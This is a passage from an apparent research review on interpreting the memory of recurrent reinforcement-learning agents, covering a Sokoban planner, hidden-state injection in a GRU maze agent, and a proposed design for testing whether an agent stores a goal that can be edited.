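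The network therefore generates and discards alternative routes, but it does not seem to rank them by predicted reward. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues nonetheless regard the activity in the path channels as similar to a value function, and call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning. That description is reasonable if strengthening some routes and pruning others counts as optimising. Parts of the network remain unexplained, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another. The findings also come from a single network design trained on a single game, and the network's layout matches the board unusually well, so an ordinary LSTM or GRU might plan differently.

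None of this identifies a goal in the agent's memory. The overall goal, a box on every target, is the same in every level, and the targets are always visible. The tendency to connect boxes to targets lies in the weights, so researchers may not be able to give the agent another goal by changing its hidden state. Changing the channels that mark target squares would come closer to changing the goal if the agent then pushed a box to an empty square and left it there.

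### Injecting a stored solution

Li, Wu and colleagues tested memory in a task where the agent observes less. A GRU agent moved through a 10 × 10 maze and saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. Its input did not include the goal's location. Each time it reached the goal, it returned to the same start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned in earlier episodes.

Once the agent had found a good route, its hidden state settled into a limit cycle, the kind of stable loop described earlier. The researchers measured stability as the average of log(δ(t+1)/δ(t)), where δ is the distance between a disturbed run and the original, so a negative value means the disturbance shrinks. Recovery from a disturbance took much longer in two video games, Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving opponents prevent the observations from repeating regularly.

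A repeating hidden state does not by itself show that an agent has learned a route. Li, Wu and colleagues repeatedly replayed one episode's observations to a trained network, starting from 100,000 random hidden states, and many runs settled into loops that produced the wrong actions. In a real maze, those actions would have led to different observations and broken the loop, so the researchers kept only loops that reproduced the original actions.

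They then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the average hidden state of each loop with a map of the agent's path. The first ten canonical correlations were all above 0.7. Overfitting cannot explain this, since two sets of 500 unrelated noise variables would reach only about 0.31 with 20,000 independent samples. In a control with random hidden states adjusted to produce the right actions, the correlations fell sharply after the first three dimensions. But these random states were not computed from observations, so the similarity of observations on similar paths could still explain part of the match.

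To test whether the agent used these dimensions, the researchers took a hidden state h* from an agent that had already settled on a good route. They converted it into CCA coordinates, replaced some of the coordinates with random noise, converted the result back and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode. They then measured how long the agent took to settle on the best route.

| Starting memory | Typical time to settle |
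|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete stored state | About 50 steps |
| Top CCA dimensions kept, the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| Top CCA dimensions randomised, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

The third row shows that the top dimensions were sufficient for the whole benefit, and the fourth row shows that they were necessary. The effect was also fairly specific to these dimensions, since randomising all the others did no visible harm. Agents with randomised top dimensions explored for about as long as agents with empty memories, so the noise had not simply left them unable to function. The researchers ran this test in only one setting, a GRU trained on mazes with a method called evolution strategies.

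The test does not show what the top dimensions represent. Li, Wu and colleagues chose them because they correlated with the agent's whole path, which includes its start, its turns and its destination. The stored state could have encoded the goal's location, the turn to take at each junction, or a signal to stop exploring and repeat a known sequence of moves. All three would produce the same behaviour from a fixed start. The injected state also contained a solution to the maze, so the experiment restored useful information without giving the agent a different goal.

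### How to isolate a goal

To test whether an agent remembers a goal, experimenters should withhold the goal from the input, write a different goal into the agent's memory and check whether it finds a suitable route there from new starting points. For example, an agent could learn to visit one of four unmarked corners of a square room. A cue at the start of each episode indicates the corner and then disappears. The agent starts from many places during training, so that it does not fail the test merely because a starting point is new. Each corner should have at least two different cues, because otherwise a memory of the cue would be indistinguishable from a memory of the goal.

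Researchers would first look for directions in the hidden state that distinguish the goals, using episodes balanced for position, heading and next action. They would then copy the values along only these directions from a donor episode into a recipient episode. They would do this only once, because repeated edits could steer the agent step by step even if it had no memory of the new goal.

The donor and recipient should be in different places. Suppose the donor is halfway along the east wall, heading south to the southeast corner, and the recipient is halfway along the west wall, heading north to the northwest corner. The recipient's behaviour after the edit would depend on what the researchers had copied.

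| What the copied directions contain | What the recipient does |
|---|---|
| The next action | Takes one step south, then returns north to its original goal |
| The route, or the displacement to the goal | Goes south to the southwest corner |
| The location of the goal | Crosses the room to the southeast corner |

Only the last outcome shows that the agent used a code for the goal's location in the room. The second outcome needs a further test, because an agent could store its goal as a distance and direction and update these as it moves. Blocking the way to the southwest corner with a wall would help. An agent that stores a distance and direction should go around the wall to the same corner, while one that replays a sequence of moves should get stuck or end up elsewhere.

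Several comparisons would show whether the effect is specific. Copying from an episode with the same goal should leave the route unchanged, and an equally large change in random directions should not send the agent to the new corner. The edited states should also resemble those of unedited agents that are in the same place and have the new goal. These agents set a realistic ceiling too, since even they will sometimes fail. If r is the proportion of episodes that end at the new goal, the effect can be expressed as

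(r_edited − r_random) / (r_natural − r_random).

A value of 0.70 after the edit, compared with 0.10 after a random change and 0.90 for unedited agents with that goal, means that the edit achieves 75 per cent of the possible effect.

Researchers should hold out some starting points and pairs of goals from the data used to find the directions, and test the edit on those. If the edit works only from familiar starting points, the directions probably encode routes. If the agent continues to its original goal, its memory may contain another copy of that goal, or the network may have undone the edit. Decoding the goal again a few steps later could help distinguish these cases, since an undone edit will no longer be readable.
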